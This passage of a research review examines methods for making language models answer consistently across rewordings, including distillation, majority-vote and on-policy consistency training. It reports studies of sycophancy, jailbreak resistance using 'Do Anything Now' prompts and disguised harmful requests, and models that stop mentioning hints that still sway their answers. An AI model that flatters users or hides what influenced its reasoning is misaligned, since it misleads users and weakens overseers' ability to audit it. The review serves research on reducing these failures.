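4. **Choose from a list.** The program removes duplicates, adds the dataset's own correct answer and a "don't know" option, and presents everything as a multiple-choice question. The teacher sees this list once with each paraphrase and picks the answer that seems most correct.

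This gives five training pairs: the original question with its original answer, and four paraphrases, each with the answer the teacher chose for it. The teacher can choose different options for different paraphrases, but it usually chooses the same one because it can compare January with July directly instead of producing an answer from scratch for each wording.

The prompts have flaws. The example for conjunctions turns "Did you want to go to the store, but were you too busy?" into "Although you were busy, did you still want to go to the store?", which no longer asks whether the person was busy. The examples for shortening answers include popular misconceptions, such as that people use only a small part of their brains. These examples are meant to demonstrate brevity, but they are an odd choice for a method whose main dataset, TruthfulQA, is a test of misconceptions.

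Raj and colleagues acknowledge that copying the dataset's correct answer onto every paraphrase would give perfect consistency without a teacher, but they argue that it loses nuance. In their example, one question asks for the fastest animal on land and another asks which animal has the running speed record. The answer to both is the cheetah, but a good reply to the second might also give the speed. Having the teacher choose an answer for each paraphrase could also help when a rewording changes the correct answer. In the *Simpsons* example, if the list contained both 1987 and 1989, the teacher could pick the date that fits the new question. Raj and colleagues did not measure how often this happens or compare their method with simple copying.

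### The effect of the prompts on the teacher

Before training any students, Raj and colleagues tested the prompts on nine models, using all 817 TruthfulQA questions with four paraphrases of each. The table gives entailment scores for five of the models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Direct answers | With Chain of Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 21.8 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 21.6 | 48.7 |
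| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 27.5 | 57.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.5 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4 | 48.2 | 90.0 |

The method roughly doubled every score in the table. Some of that increase comes from the answer format. Two free-form answers can mean the same thing and still get a low entailment score because they differ in length or detail, whereas two choices from the same short list are often identical.

Greater agreement also does not make the answers more accurate. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier version, Ask-to-Choose, in which the options were the model's own answers. The entailment score of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, rose from 35.5 to 84.4. Its accuracy changed little, falling from 42.1 to 41.0 on one automatic measure and rising from 43.9 to 45.5 on another.

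Ask-to-Choose also made some models less consistent. StableVicuna-13B fell from 24.9 to 10.3 and Llama 2 13B from 13.6 to 9.8. Raj and colleagues suspect that these models could not follow the multiple-choice prompt. Asked which part of a chili pepper is the spiciest, text-davinci-003 picked the correct option, the placenta, while Llama 2 13B ignored the options and wrote a misspelled passage about capsaicinoids. The method therefore needs a teacher that follows instructions reliably.

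Ask-to-Choose is also slow because it makes six model calls for every question. With distillation, those calls are needed only to prepare the training data, and the student then answers each question in a single call.

### How much the students gained

Raj and colleagues used GPT-4's chosen answers to train Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. The small training set came from 90% of the TruthfulQA questions, or about 735. The large one added 3,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, AmbigQA, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. With the paraphrases, the two sets would contain roughly 3,700 and 18,700 pairs.

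They trained each student with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's weights. They also trained versions without Chain of Guidance for comparison. The table shows entailment scores on held-out questions from the same datasets. Scores for the small set can't be compared with scores for the large set because the test questions differ.

| Training | Llama 2, small set | Llama 3, small set | Llama 2, large set | Llama 3, large set |
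|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8 | 21.6 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| LoRA | 23.2 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| LoRA with Chain of Guidance | 26.5 | 27.0 | 27.8 | 30.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 38.8 | 50.1 | 34.5 | 33.3 |
| Full fine-tuning with Chain of Guidance | 42.1 | 53.1 | 37.4 | 36.5 |

The paper's abstract describes the trained models as "more than twice as consistent" as the originals. On the small set, full fine-tuning with Chain of Guidance raises Llama 3 from 21.6 to 53.1. But full fine-tuning without it reaches 50.1, so the method accounts for only 3.0 of the 31.5 points gained. With LoRA, Chain of Guidance accounts for 3.4 of the 5.4 points gained.

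Chain of Guidance adds between 2.9 and 3.4 points in seven of the table's eight comparisons. In the eighth, Llama 3 with LoRA on the large set, it adds 6.9. That figure is doubtful because the comparison model's three consistency scores are identical on the large and small sets, which looks like a copying error. A gain of about three points is the safer estimate.

The effect of ordinary fine-tuning is less certain than the table suggests. For both models, the "before" entailment scores on the held-out tenth of TruthfulQA are identical to those on all 817 questions. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the scores before and after training may come from different sets of questions. Still, a large effect from fine-tuning alone would fit Choi's finding that small models can become much less sensitive to wording after training under a single instruction.

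It is also unclear what caused the remaining three points. Neither the main text nor the appendix specifies what data the comparison models were trained on. If it was the original questions alone, the Chain of Guidance models had about five times as many examples, and any reasonable set of paraphrases might have produced the same gain. If it was the same paraphrases with GPT-4's direct answers, the gain would come from settling on an answer. A fair test of the teacher's contribution would use the same paraphrases in both training sets and, in one of them, give every paraphrase the dataset's answer to the original question.

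Training for consistency sometimes lowered answer quality. Raj and colleagues measured quality with BERTScore, which uses word vectors to compare the students' answers with the correct ones. Adding Chain of Guidance to full fine-tuning lowered this score in all four comparisons, by 0.011 to 0.037 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With LoRA, it raised the score in three comparisons and lowered it in one.

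### Checking the gain by hand

A model can raise its entailment score just by writing shorter and more uniform answers. To check for this, Raj and colleagues had people label the answers of three versions of Llama 2 7B as correct or incorrect. They then counted the paraphrase pairs for which both answers were correct.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Correct answers (%) | Pairs with both answers correct (%) |
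|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.9 | 32.6 |
| LoRA | 52.3 | 32.5 |
| LoRA with Chain of Guidance | 53.1 | 34.7 |

The share of consistently correct pairs rose by 2.1 percentage points. If the test set had 82 questions with five wordings each, that is a difference of about 17 pairs out of 820, and pairs from the same question are not independent. The improvement could easily be due to chance.

Dividing the table's second column by its first shows how often a model that answers one wording correctly also answers another correctly. The rate is 65% for the original model, 62% after LoRA and 65% after LoRA with Chain of Guidance. Chain of Guidance therefore improved on ordinary LoRA, but only returned the rate to its original level. The model trained with it had more consistently correct pairs than the original because it answered more questions correctly.

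Some individual answers did become more consistent. When asked when the Earth is closest to the Sun, the original Llama 2 answered January to one wording of the question and July to another, while the trained model answered January to both. It also stopped contradicting itself about whether the victim in a US domestic violence case can drop the charges.

Raj and colleagues did not repeat the human check on the fully fine-tuned models, which had the largest gains in entailment. For these models, it is therefore hardest to tell how much of the gain comes from agreement in meaning and how much from a change of style.

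### Which parts of the method matter

Further experiments changed one part of the method at a time, always with Llama 3 8B and LoRA. On the small set, the choice of teacher had the largest effect. The student scored 27.0 with GPT-4's data, 22.5 with data from Llama 3 8B itself, and 20.2 with data from Llama 2 7B. Ordinary LoRA without Chain of Guidance scored 23.6, higher than the student scored with either weaker teacher. The teachers ranked in the same order on the large set, with scores of 30.5, 25.1 and 23.6.

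This fits the teachers' own consistency scores, which were 90.0 for GPT-4 with the prompts and under 50 for the two Llama models. But the smaller models may also have written worse paraphrases, since Raj and colleagues say these models generated their own versions of the datasets. The experiment does not separate the quality of the teacher's questions from that of its answers.

More paraphrases also helped, with diminishing returns. On the small set, the student scored 24.5 with two paraphrases per question, 26.1 with three and 27.0 with four. Each extra paraphrase also adds training examples, so the gains may not come from variety alone.

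Shortening the answers before the multiple-choice step raised the score from 25.5 to 27.0 on the small set and from 25.3 to 30.5 on the large one. Short options are probably easier for the teacher to compare. They also give the student more uniform answers to imitate, which would raise its entailment score even if its knowledge stayed the same.

### Unfamiliar questions and other abilities

The student models trained only on TruthfulQA were also tested on questions from the other three datasets. After full fine-tuning, they were clearly more consistent on all three than the original models. After LoRA, Llama 3 was slightly more consistent and Llama 2 slightly less so. LoRA, which trains only a small number of weights, seems to have taught the models more about the style of one dataset than about answering consistently when the wording changes.

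However, full fine-tuning generally damaged performance on other tasks more than LoRA did, and the large training set did more damage than the small one. Raj and colleagues ran standard benchmarks before and after training. Performance fell clearly on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, but little or not at all on Hellaswag and Winogrande, two tests of common sense. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose. They describe the fully fine-tuned models trained on the large set as "unusable in a number of other tasks".

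Their explanation is overfitting to the training questions. The training also rewards replies of a few words, which may hurt accuracy on GSM8K because a model usually has to write out several steps to solve those problems. Short answers cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B also lost accuracy in mathematics in *RoParQ*, whose training includes written reasoning.

Raj and colleagues recommend combining Chain of Guidance with LoRA, which takes less compute and does less harm. But LoRA also produced smaller gains and transferred poorly to other datasets.

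Long answers were another weak point. On 200 questions from ELI5, which asks for plain explanations of complicated topics, Llama 3's entailment score rose from 8.4 to 13.4 after LoRA with the small set and to 14.0 with the large one. Ordinary LoRA reached 10.2 and 11.6. The scores are low partly because the automatic measure often fails to detect agreement between long texts. For example, one trained model's explanation of an American football tactic got a low score even though it was much the same as the reference answer, only longer. GPT-4 made many of the same mistakes when Raj and colleagues used it as the judge.

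The method did little against hostile additions to the prompt. Raj and colleagues added text to the TruthfulQA test questions, either an instruction to print an irrelevant phrase or one of four "Do Anything Now" texts, which people use to get models to ignore their rules. Llama 3's entailment score was 37.5 before training and 37.1 or 36.7 after, depending on the training set. Ordinary LoRA lowered it slightly more, to 36.2 and 35.4.

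### Limits of learning from a teacher

A student trained on a teacher's answers also learns the teacher's mistakes. If GPT-4 chooses the same wrong option for all five wordings of a question, the training data are perfectly consistent and the student learns to give that wrong answer every time. Including the correct answer among the options reduces this risk, but this can't be done when the answer isn't known, which is when a teacher would be most useful.

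In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), training a small model on unverified synthetic advice made its answers more similar to those of the model that wrote the advice, but less factually reliable. An evaluation that used the synthetic answers as its reference could have scored this as an improvement.

The teacher also has to suit the task. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students' performance could drop by up to 40% if their teacher had not been fine-tuned in the relevant domain. Otherwise, better teachers did not reliably produce better students, though teacher quality mattered more in mathematics than in open-ended reasoning.

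Leaving out questions that the teacher answers inconsistently may help. *DeltaPrompts* (2026) tested this with models that process both images and text, sampling 16 answers to each question from the teacher. Training on questions for which fewer than half of the answers agreed made the student worse. Requiring all 16 to agree gave slightly worse results than requiring at least half. The experiment concerns repeated answers to one wording rather than to paraphrases, but it suggests that a teacher's answers need to be reasonably consistent, though not unanimous.

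Even with a good teacher, the best student scored only 53.1, far behind the 90.0 of GPT-4 with the prompts. Llama 3 scored only 27.0 after LoRA training, compared with 48.7 without fine-tuning when it was given the Chain of Guidance prompts directly. The test questions may differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that LoRA training captured only a small part of what the prompts achieve.

Students normally seem to lose some of the teacher's consistency in distillation. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), 20 students started from the same weights and learned from the same teacher outputs. They all ended up close to the teacher on average, but their answers varied slightly more than the teacher's when they answered the same prompt repeatedly.

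Cost was a minor obstacle in these experiments. Raj and colleagues spent about $7 generating the small dataset and $136 generating the large one. Training Llama 2 on the large dataset cost $7 with LoRA and $17 with full fine-tuning, so most of the money for that dataset went to the teacher. The cost would rise with more questions and paraphrases, or with a stronger, more expensive teacher.

Access to a teacher may be harder to secure. Commercial providers can forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs, and may be able to enforce this technically. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan (2026) adjusted teachers so that they kept their own performance but students trained on them failed. The same technique can also make a teacher easier to learn from.

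### Other work with stronger teachers

Few other studies from 2025 or 2026 have tried to distil consistency across paraphrases from a stronger model. Two have tried something similar. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) concerns models that check solutions to mathematical problems step by step. Such a model should accept a valid solution even if the method is unusual. Training GPT-OSS 20B on a teacher's explanations raised its step-level accuracy on one type of valid variation from 24% to 95%. The same training worked poorly for another model, possibly because the teacher's style of explanation did not suit that model.

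*Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) applies the idea earlier, during pretraining. The teacher and the student both read the same corrupted text, and the student learns to match the teacher's prediction. The method improved small students. Training the student without a teacher, to predict the original next word from corrupted text, helped little and sometimes did harm. The corruptions are not paraphrases, but the result shows that a teacher can be more useful than a copied label because it can supply a target that fits the altered input.

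Distillation may also improve consistency as a side effect. Qwen3-4B was unusually consistent on the mathematics questions in *RoParQ* before any consistency training. Its accuracy varied by an average of 4.5 points across wordings, compared with 6.1 for Qwen3-30B and 7.4 for Llama 3.1 405B. *RoParQ* suggests that this may be because Qwen trains its small models on the outputs of large ones, but does not test this. On general knowledge, the 4B model was less consistent than the 30B one.

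All the student models in the Chain of Guidance experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer small models are more consistent to begin with. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) compared three open models on four difficult tests, using prompts that differed in wording, detail and layout. The standard deviation of their average scores across these prompts was between 0.3 and 1.9 points. Averages can hide changes in individual answers, but Chain of Guidance, which added about three points of entailment to Llama 2 and Llama 3, may help such models less. Nobody appears to have tested it on them.

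## Using the model as its own teacher

A model can also supply its own training targets, which removes the need for a stronger teacher and for a correct answer to every question. It is less obvious why this should work, since a model that merely copies its own answers learns nothing new. In the Chain of Guidance experiments, Llama 3 8B did not benefit from data it had generated itself.

Self-distillation can help when a model answers better under some prompts than under others. Some researchers pool the model's predictions under several prompts and train it to give the pooled answer under all of them. Others take the model's answer to a plain question and train it to give the same answer when the prompt also contains something distracting.

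### Making prompt templates teach one another

Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, developed an early form of pooling called swarm distillation. It needs unlabelled examples and several prompt templates for the same task:

1. Insert an example into every template and record the probability that the model gives to each possible answer.
2. Pair the templates at random.
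3. In each pair, hold one template's probabilities fixed and train the model to match them under the other template.

Over many pairs, every template acts as both teacher and student. If five templates give "Yes" probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 10%, training pulls all of them towards the average, 62%.

The loss does not depend on the correct answer, so a model can minimise it by giving the same answer to every input. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues trained with very small LoRA matrices, which added about 1.7 million parameters to a model with 3 billion. They also tracked Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does but works for any number of templates. They kept the version of the model from just before kappa began a steady decline.

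Kappa can reveal that a model has collapsed toward a single answer even when raw consistency has risen. If a model splits its answers evenly between Yes and No, and its answers agree across templates 80% of the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.60. If training then makes it answer Yes 95% of the time and agreement rises to 92%, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa falls to 0.16.

The experiments used T0, a model trained on many tasks written as prompts, and 11 classification datasets. When Zhou and colleagues removed the safeguards, by updating all the weights and not using kappa to choose a version, the model collapsed on almost every dataset. On Story Cloze, where it picks one of two endings for a story, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 51.5%, about what guessing would give.

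With both safeguards, accuracy rose on 9 of the 11 datasets. The largest gain was on RTE, from 64.6% to 75.2%, but the researchers tuned their training settings on the same labelled RTE validation data they used to report results. On some other datasets, most of the gain did not depend on agreement between templates. In a control experiment where each template learned only from its own predictions, accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 27.8% to 32.5%, compared with 34.2% for swarm distillation.

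Kappa, which measures agreement between templates after correcting for chance, can rise even as the model's answers get worse. On WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to, kappa rose from 0.26 to 0.46 but accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.3%. An earlier version of the model from the same training run had been more accurate than the original, but only labelled data could have identified it.

Swarm distillation needs little data. Ten unlabelled examples were enough for a clear gain on the two datasets Zhou and colleagues examined, and four templates worked about as well as a larger set. The gains levelled off quickly, so more unlabelled data would not have helped much.

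### Training towards the majority answer

Averaging has an obvious drawback. In the example with five templates, it makes the most confident template less confident because one template disagrees. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, use a majority vote instead. Their method treats each question in one of three ways:

- **No answer wins more than half of the templates.** The method skips the question.
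- **All templates confidently give the same answer.** The method trains the model on that answer with the ordinary loss and adds a JS divergence term that brings the templates' probabilities closer together.
- **The templates disagree, or agree with little confidence.** The method trains the model on the majority answer under every template. It also selects the most confident templates in the majority and uses a KL term to pull all the others towards their average.

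In the example, "Yes" wins by four votes to one. The template that disagrees gets most of the correction, because its ordinary loss for "Yes" is 2.30, compared with 0.11 for the most confident template. If the confident group consists of the templates at 90% and 80%, the other three move towards 85%, whereas swarm distillation would move them towards 62%.

Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA on the same 11 datasets. The table shows averages over all of them. F1 is a classification score that accounts for both missed and false labels, and the last column shows the standard deviation of F1 across templates.

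| Training | Pairwise consistency (%) | F1 | Spread of F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 47.5 | 10.0 |
| Swarm distillation | 66.5 | 48.9 | 9.6 |
| Majority answer only | 78.5 | 55.9 | 7.0 |
| Full Flip-Flop method | 78.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |

The vote accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Pulling the other templates towards a confident group adds 0.6 points to F1 and nothing to consistency. A second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gained 14.2 points in consistency and 8.0 in F1 from the full method.

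A majority vote across wordings helps when a model is right more often than not. If a model answers a Yes-or-No question correctly for 60% of wordings and its errors are independent, the majority answer from five wordings is right 68% of the time. If the model is right for only 40% of wordings, the majority answer is right 32% of the time, and training on it makes the model less accurate. Real errors are not independent, which weakens both effects.

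This pattern appears in the individual datasets. On HellaSwag, F1 rose from 35.4 to 70.3. On the hardest part of ANLI, which asks whether one text follows from another, consistency rose from 52.8% to 68.7% but F1 rose only from 31.0 to 35.8, so the model mostly learned to give wrong answers more consistently. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, consistency rose by 2 points and F1 fell slightly. The original model's majority answers were also least reliable on WiC.

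The improvement partly carried over to other tasks. Hejabi and colleagues trained the model on one dataset at a time and tested it on the other ten. Consistency rose in 64 of 80 combinations, by 7.5 points on average. This figure is somewhat inflated because they did not train on the three datasets where the method had done poorly. In another test, models trained with only five templates also became more consistent under templates not used in training.

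The loss uses no correct answers, but the researchers used labelled validation data to choose which version of each model to keep, so the experiment does not show how the method would perform without any labels. Without them, it could be hard to know when to stop training. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that training on majority votes can improve a model at first and then make it collapse as it learns to exploit its own labels. Some newer methods therefore filter out uncertain votes or use a teacher that changes slowly.

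### Training on the answer to a clean prompt

Pooling treats all prompts alike. If researchers know in advance which prompt is likely to get the better answer, they can use that answer as the target. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user even when the user is wrong.

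This widens the meaning of "equivalent input". The question is worded the same, but the altered prompt adds content that should not affect the answer, such as "I think the answer is B". That addition conveys the user's opinion, so the two prompts differ in meaning and are equivalent only in that they have the same correct answer.

First, the model answers a clean prompt, using step-by-step reasoning in half of the examples. A program then adds a hint to the prompt that favours a randomly chosen option. Finally, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give its original response to the altered prompt. Because the hint sometimes favours the correct option, the training does not teach the model that users are always wrong.

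Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, using only hints in which the user suggests an answer. They added 10,000 ordinary instructions, with the model's own responses, so that it would not forget how to follow instructions. They also trained a control model on its own responses to clean prompts, with the same added instructions.

The next table shows how much more often each model picked a particular wrong answer when the prompt favoured it. For "Are you sure?" and option order, it shows the share of answers that changed.

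| Altered content | Before (%) | Control (%) | Consistency training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes a wrongly answered example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Two options swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight types not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

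The effect of the hint used in training fell by 86%, and the effect of other types of hint fell by an average of 37%. Training on the model's own clean answers, with no hints, accounts for some of this. Varying the hint's wording also helped, as varying prompt templates did in PAFT. The training hint had 64 slightly different wordings, and when Chua and colleagues used only one, the average reduction for the other types fell from 37% to 20%.

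The training did not help when the order of two options was swapped. A swap adds no text that a model could learn to ignore, and there is no clean version of the prompt to take the target from, because the options have to appear in some order.

The training did not make the model more consistent across paraphrases either, so learning to ignore a user's opinion is evidently a different skill from recognising that two questions are the same. Chua and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 10 paraphrases of each of 600 questions, checked by hand that the correct answers stayed the same, and measured the entropy of the model's answers. Entropy is zero if all 10 answers agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two options. It was 1.01 bits for the original model and 1.10 bits for both the trained model and the control. GPT-4 scored 0.76 bits, so there was room for improvement.

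Accuracy on clean prompts changed little, from 62.9% to 61.5%, but accuracy on a set of tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. A model that learns to ignore some parts of a prompt can also ignore parts it needs for the task.

### Why the targets have to be fresh

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that the clean answers should come from the model that is about to be trained. Any competent model could supply the answers, and reusing an existing dataset would be cheaper than generating a new one, but they give two reasons against using an older model's answers. If the developer has changed its guidelines since those answers were written, training on them teaches an outdated policy. If the older model was less capable, the new one may learn to give worse answers.

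The argument about capability has better evidence in some settings than in others. In tests on Google's Gemma and Gemini models, old answers generally gave worse results than fresh ones for reducing sycophancy, but not consistently for resisting adversarial prompts. The old answers for sycophancy came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was much weaker than most of the models being trained, and those for adversarial prompts from the previous generation of the same model family. Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training, which trains the model to match its internal states, rather than its words, across the two prompts.

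Training the student on its own fresh answers also limits what else it learns. It mainly has to learn to respond as though the added text were absent, whereas answers written by another model would also teach it that model's style and errors.

Even fresh answers go out of date during training, because the model changes while the answers stay fixed. The student also trains only on text written under the clean prompt. In real use, it might begin its reasoning with "The user is confident that it's C", a sentence that probably never occurs in the training answers. Offline training gives it no practice in recovering from such a start.

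### On-policy consistency training

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address this by having the student write the responses during training. The student and the teacher start as the same model, and the teacher's weights stay frozen. At each step, the student responds to the altered prompt. The teacher writes nothing. It receives the clean prompt followed by the student's response, and calculates how probable each token (a word or part of a word) would have been. Training then reduces the following quantity for each token:

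log-ratio = log(student's probability for the token, given the altered prompt) − log(teacher's probability for it, given the clean prompt)

Suppose the correct answer is D, but the altered prompt includes a claim that it is C. The student writes C, which it gave a probability of 60%. The teacher gives C only 15% at the same point. With natural logarithms, the log-ratio is log(0.60 / 0.15) = 1.39, which is positive, so training makes C less likely there. If the student had instead written D, which it gave 40% and the teacher gave 85%, the log-ratio would have been −0.75, and training would have made D more likely.

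The student writes C 60% of the time and D 40% of the time, so the average log-ratio is 0.6 × 1.39 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.53. This average is the KL divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

The teacher's probabilities also depend on what the student has already written. If the student has written three paragraphs arguing for C, the teacher may also give C a high probability. Much of the correction therefore has to come earlier, when the reasoning starts to shift towards the hint.

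### Results for sycophancy

Han and colleagues trained three models on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions, with hints that always favoured a wrong answer, and tested them on 2,000 others. The offline version used the models' own clean responses as fixed targets, as Chua and colleagues had done. The table shows how often each model chose the answer the user suggested.

| Model | Before (%) | Offline (%) | On-policy (%) |
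|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 12.9 | 8.6 |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8 | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9 | 8.7 | 6.7 |
| Average | 15.4 | 11.2 | 8.1 |

These figures understate the difference between the methods, because models sometimes choose the same wrong answer without a hint. With those cases subtracted, the hint's average effect was 9.7 points before training, 5.5 after offline training and 2.4 after on-policy training. On-policy training removed about three quarters of the effect, and offline training removed a little over two fifths.

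Since every hint was wrong, a model could have done well by avoiding whatever answer the user suggested. The trained models do not seem to have done this, because they still chose the suggested answer slightly more often with the hint than without it.

One test question asked what raises the risk of lung cancer, and the altered prompt attributed a wrong answer to "a leading expert". After offline training, Qwen3-8B cited a relevant clinical study and identified the correct answer, high-dose beta-carotene supplements, but still chose the expert's answer. After on-policy training, it cited the study and answered correctly.

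The advantage of on-policy training is less consistent when measured as agreement between the two prompts. Qwen3-8B gave the same answer with and without the hint on 84.3% of questions before training, 84.6% after offline training and 89.5% after on-policy training. For Nemotron-30B, the figures were 78.4%, 86.0% and 86.7%, so the two methods were nearly equal. The best trained model still changed its answer on about a tenth of the questions.

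On-policy training also had more responses to learn from in this comparison. The student wrote four responses to each altered prompt, while offline training used one fixed response per question. The on-policy runs for sycophancy took about 48 hours and cost about $50 in computing, compared with 2.5 hours and $9 for the offline runs.

### Effects on other abilities

Han and colleagues also trained models to refuse harmful requests that a user disguises, for example as part of a story. The teacher received the direct request, which it would normally refuse. Both kinds of training stopped nearly all attacks from a fixed collection. When another model learned to attack each defence, on-policy training was more effective on the two Qwen models and about equally effective on gpt-oss-20b.

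Offline training sometimes did serious damage to other abilities. The abstract cites a drop of 28 points on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, without naming the setting. Some of the results after training against disguised requests were worse than that:

| Model | MATH-500 before (%) | Offline (%) | On-policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.8 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
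| gpt-oss-20b | 90.6 | 6.8 | 88.4 |

On-policy training avoided almost all of the damage in gpt-oss-20b, but Qwen3-8B still lost more than 21 points, so the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title does not hold for every model. The offline baseline seems to have lacked the ordinary instructions that Chua and colleagues mixed into their data. Adding them might have prevented some of its losses.

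### Hints that still work but go unmentioned

Training a model to reproduce a clean response teaches it both to ignore the hint and not to mention it, so the model may stop mentioning a hint that still influences it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied bias-augmented consistency training to Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b and examined the questions where a hint still changed the answer. On these, the trained models mentioned the hint much less often than before, which made their reasoning less useful for finding out what had influenced the answer. Control models trained on clean prompts showed no such drop. With gpt-oss-20b, the training also did not reduce the average effect of hint types it had not covered.

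Their alternative, rate matching, compares only how often the model follows the hint. Suppose it chooses the suggested answer in 40% of its responses to the altered prompt and 5% of its responses to the clean one. Each response to the altered prompt then earns this reward:

reward = −(0.40 − 0.05) × (F − 0.40)

F is 1 if the response follows the hint and 0 otherwise. A response gets −0.21 if it follows the hint and +0.14 if it doesn't, regardless of its reasoning. On unfamiliar hints, training with these values reduced hint-following as much as bias-augmented training in Llama and more in gpt-oss-20b, and the models mostly kept mentioning the hints. It worked with 64 training questions, while bias-augmented training needed at least 2,000, but it required 256 sampled responses per question.

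Imran and colleagues did not test on-policy consistency training, but it should create some of the same pressure, because a sentence about the user's hint is improbable under a clean prompt and so gets a high log-ratio. One of Han and colleagues' examples suggests that the pressure is not overwhelming. After on-policy training, gpt-oss-20b still noted that the user wanted an argument for option D, and then rejected D as wrong.

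### What the clean prompt has to supply

All the methods that use a clean prompt assume that the model already behaves well on it. If the model answers the plain question wrongly, training teaches it to give the same wrong answer when a user disagrees, even if the user is right. When training a model to refuse disguised requests, Irpan and colleagues therefore used only examples where it had refused the direct version. Without this filter, the model could become consistently unsafe. Consistency training can also strengthen an existing flaw. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found this for sycophancy with methods that score and select the model's own answers.

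If the model answers the plain question poorly, the teacher can receive a more helpful prompt. Han and colleagues tried this with safety warnings. For example, a user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The student sees only the request, while the teacher also sees a note that children under two should not eat them uncut. The student learns to give the warning without the note. On-policy training did better than offline training on two of three models and about as well on the third. This method still relies on knowledge the model already has, and someone must write the notes.

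A majority vote can supply the additional information instead. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) have a model solve each problem several times, then select the most common answer. A frozen copy of the model receives a solution that reaches this answer and supervises the student's own attempts token by token. On mathematical and scientific problems, this raised the success rate of single attempts by up to 12 points. After training, the model solved some problems that it had failed in all 32 earlier attempts. However, the votes come from repeated attempts at one wording, so the results do not show whether the method would make answers more consistent across paraphrases.

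## Losses that penalise disagreement between outputs

A consistency loss can compare a model's outputs for two wordings of an input and penalise the difference, without treating either output as correct. The methods described so far instead train the model towards a target, such as a correct label, a teacher's answer or the majority answer across templates. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* gives the general form of the loss as d(f(x₁), f(x₂)), where x₁ and x₂ are two versions of an input, f is a function of the model's outputs or internal states, and d is a measure of distance. The simplest choice for f is the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers.

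### From matching answers to matching probabilities

The most direct loss would be 0 when the model's top answers to two wordings match and 1 when they differ. But training works by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, and tiny changes almost never affect this loss. Suppose a model gives Yes a probability of 70% under one wording and 40% under another, and gives No the rest. Raising the 40% to 45% would bring the two closer, but the top answer to the second wording would still be No, and the loss would still be 1. The loss would change only when Yes passed 50%, so until then it couldn't be used to work out how to adjust the weights.

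Elazar and colleagues therefore compare the whole distributions, using the KL divergence in both directions:

two-way KL = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)

In the example, P is (0.7, 0.3) and Q is (0.4, 0.6). With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.184 from P to Q and 0.192 from Q to P, for a total of 0.376. Raising Q's first probability from 0.4 to 0.45 lowers the total to 0.262, so the loss now provides a gradient for training. The JS divergence is the mean of the KL divergences of P and Q from their average distribution, (0.55, 0.45). Those divergences are 0.047 and 0.045, so the JS divergence is 0.046.

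The two-way KL penalises confident contradictions much more heavily than the JS divergence does. If a model is 99.9% sure of Yes under one wording and 99.9% sure of No under the other, the two-way KL is 13.8 and the JS divergence is 0.69. A few such pairs can dominate training with the two-way KL, which is a problem if they are faulty paraphrases whose correct answers differ.

Neither measure directly shows whether the model's top answers agree. If the probability of Yes is 51% under one wording and 49% under the other, the top answers differ but the two-way KL is below 0.002. With probabilities of 99% and 60%, the top answers agree but the two-way KL is 1.63. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether a lower loss has made the answers more consistent.

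### The ParaRel experiment

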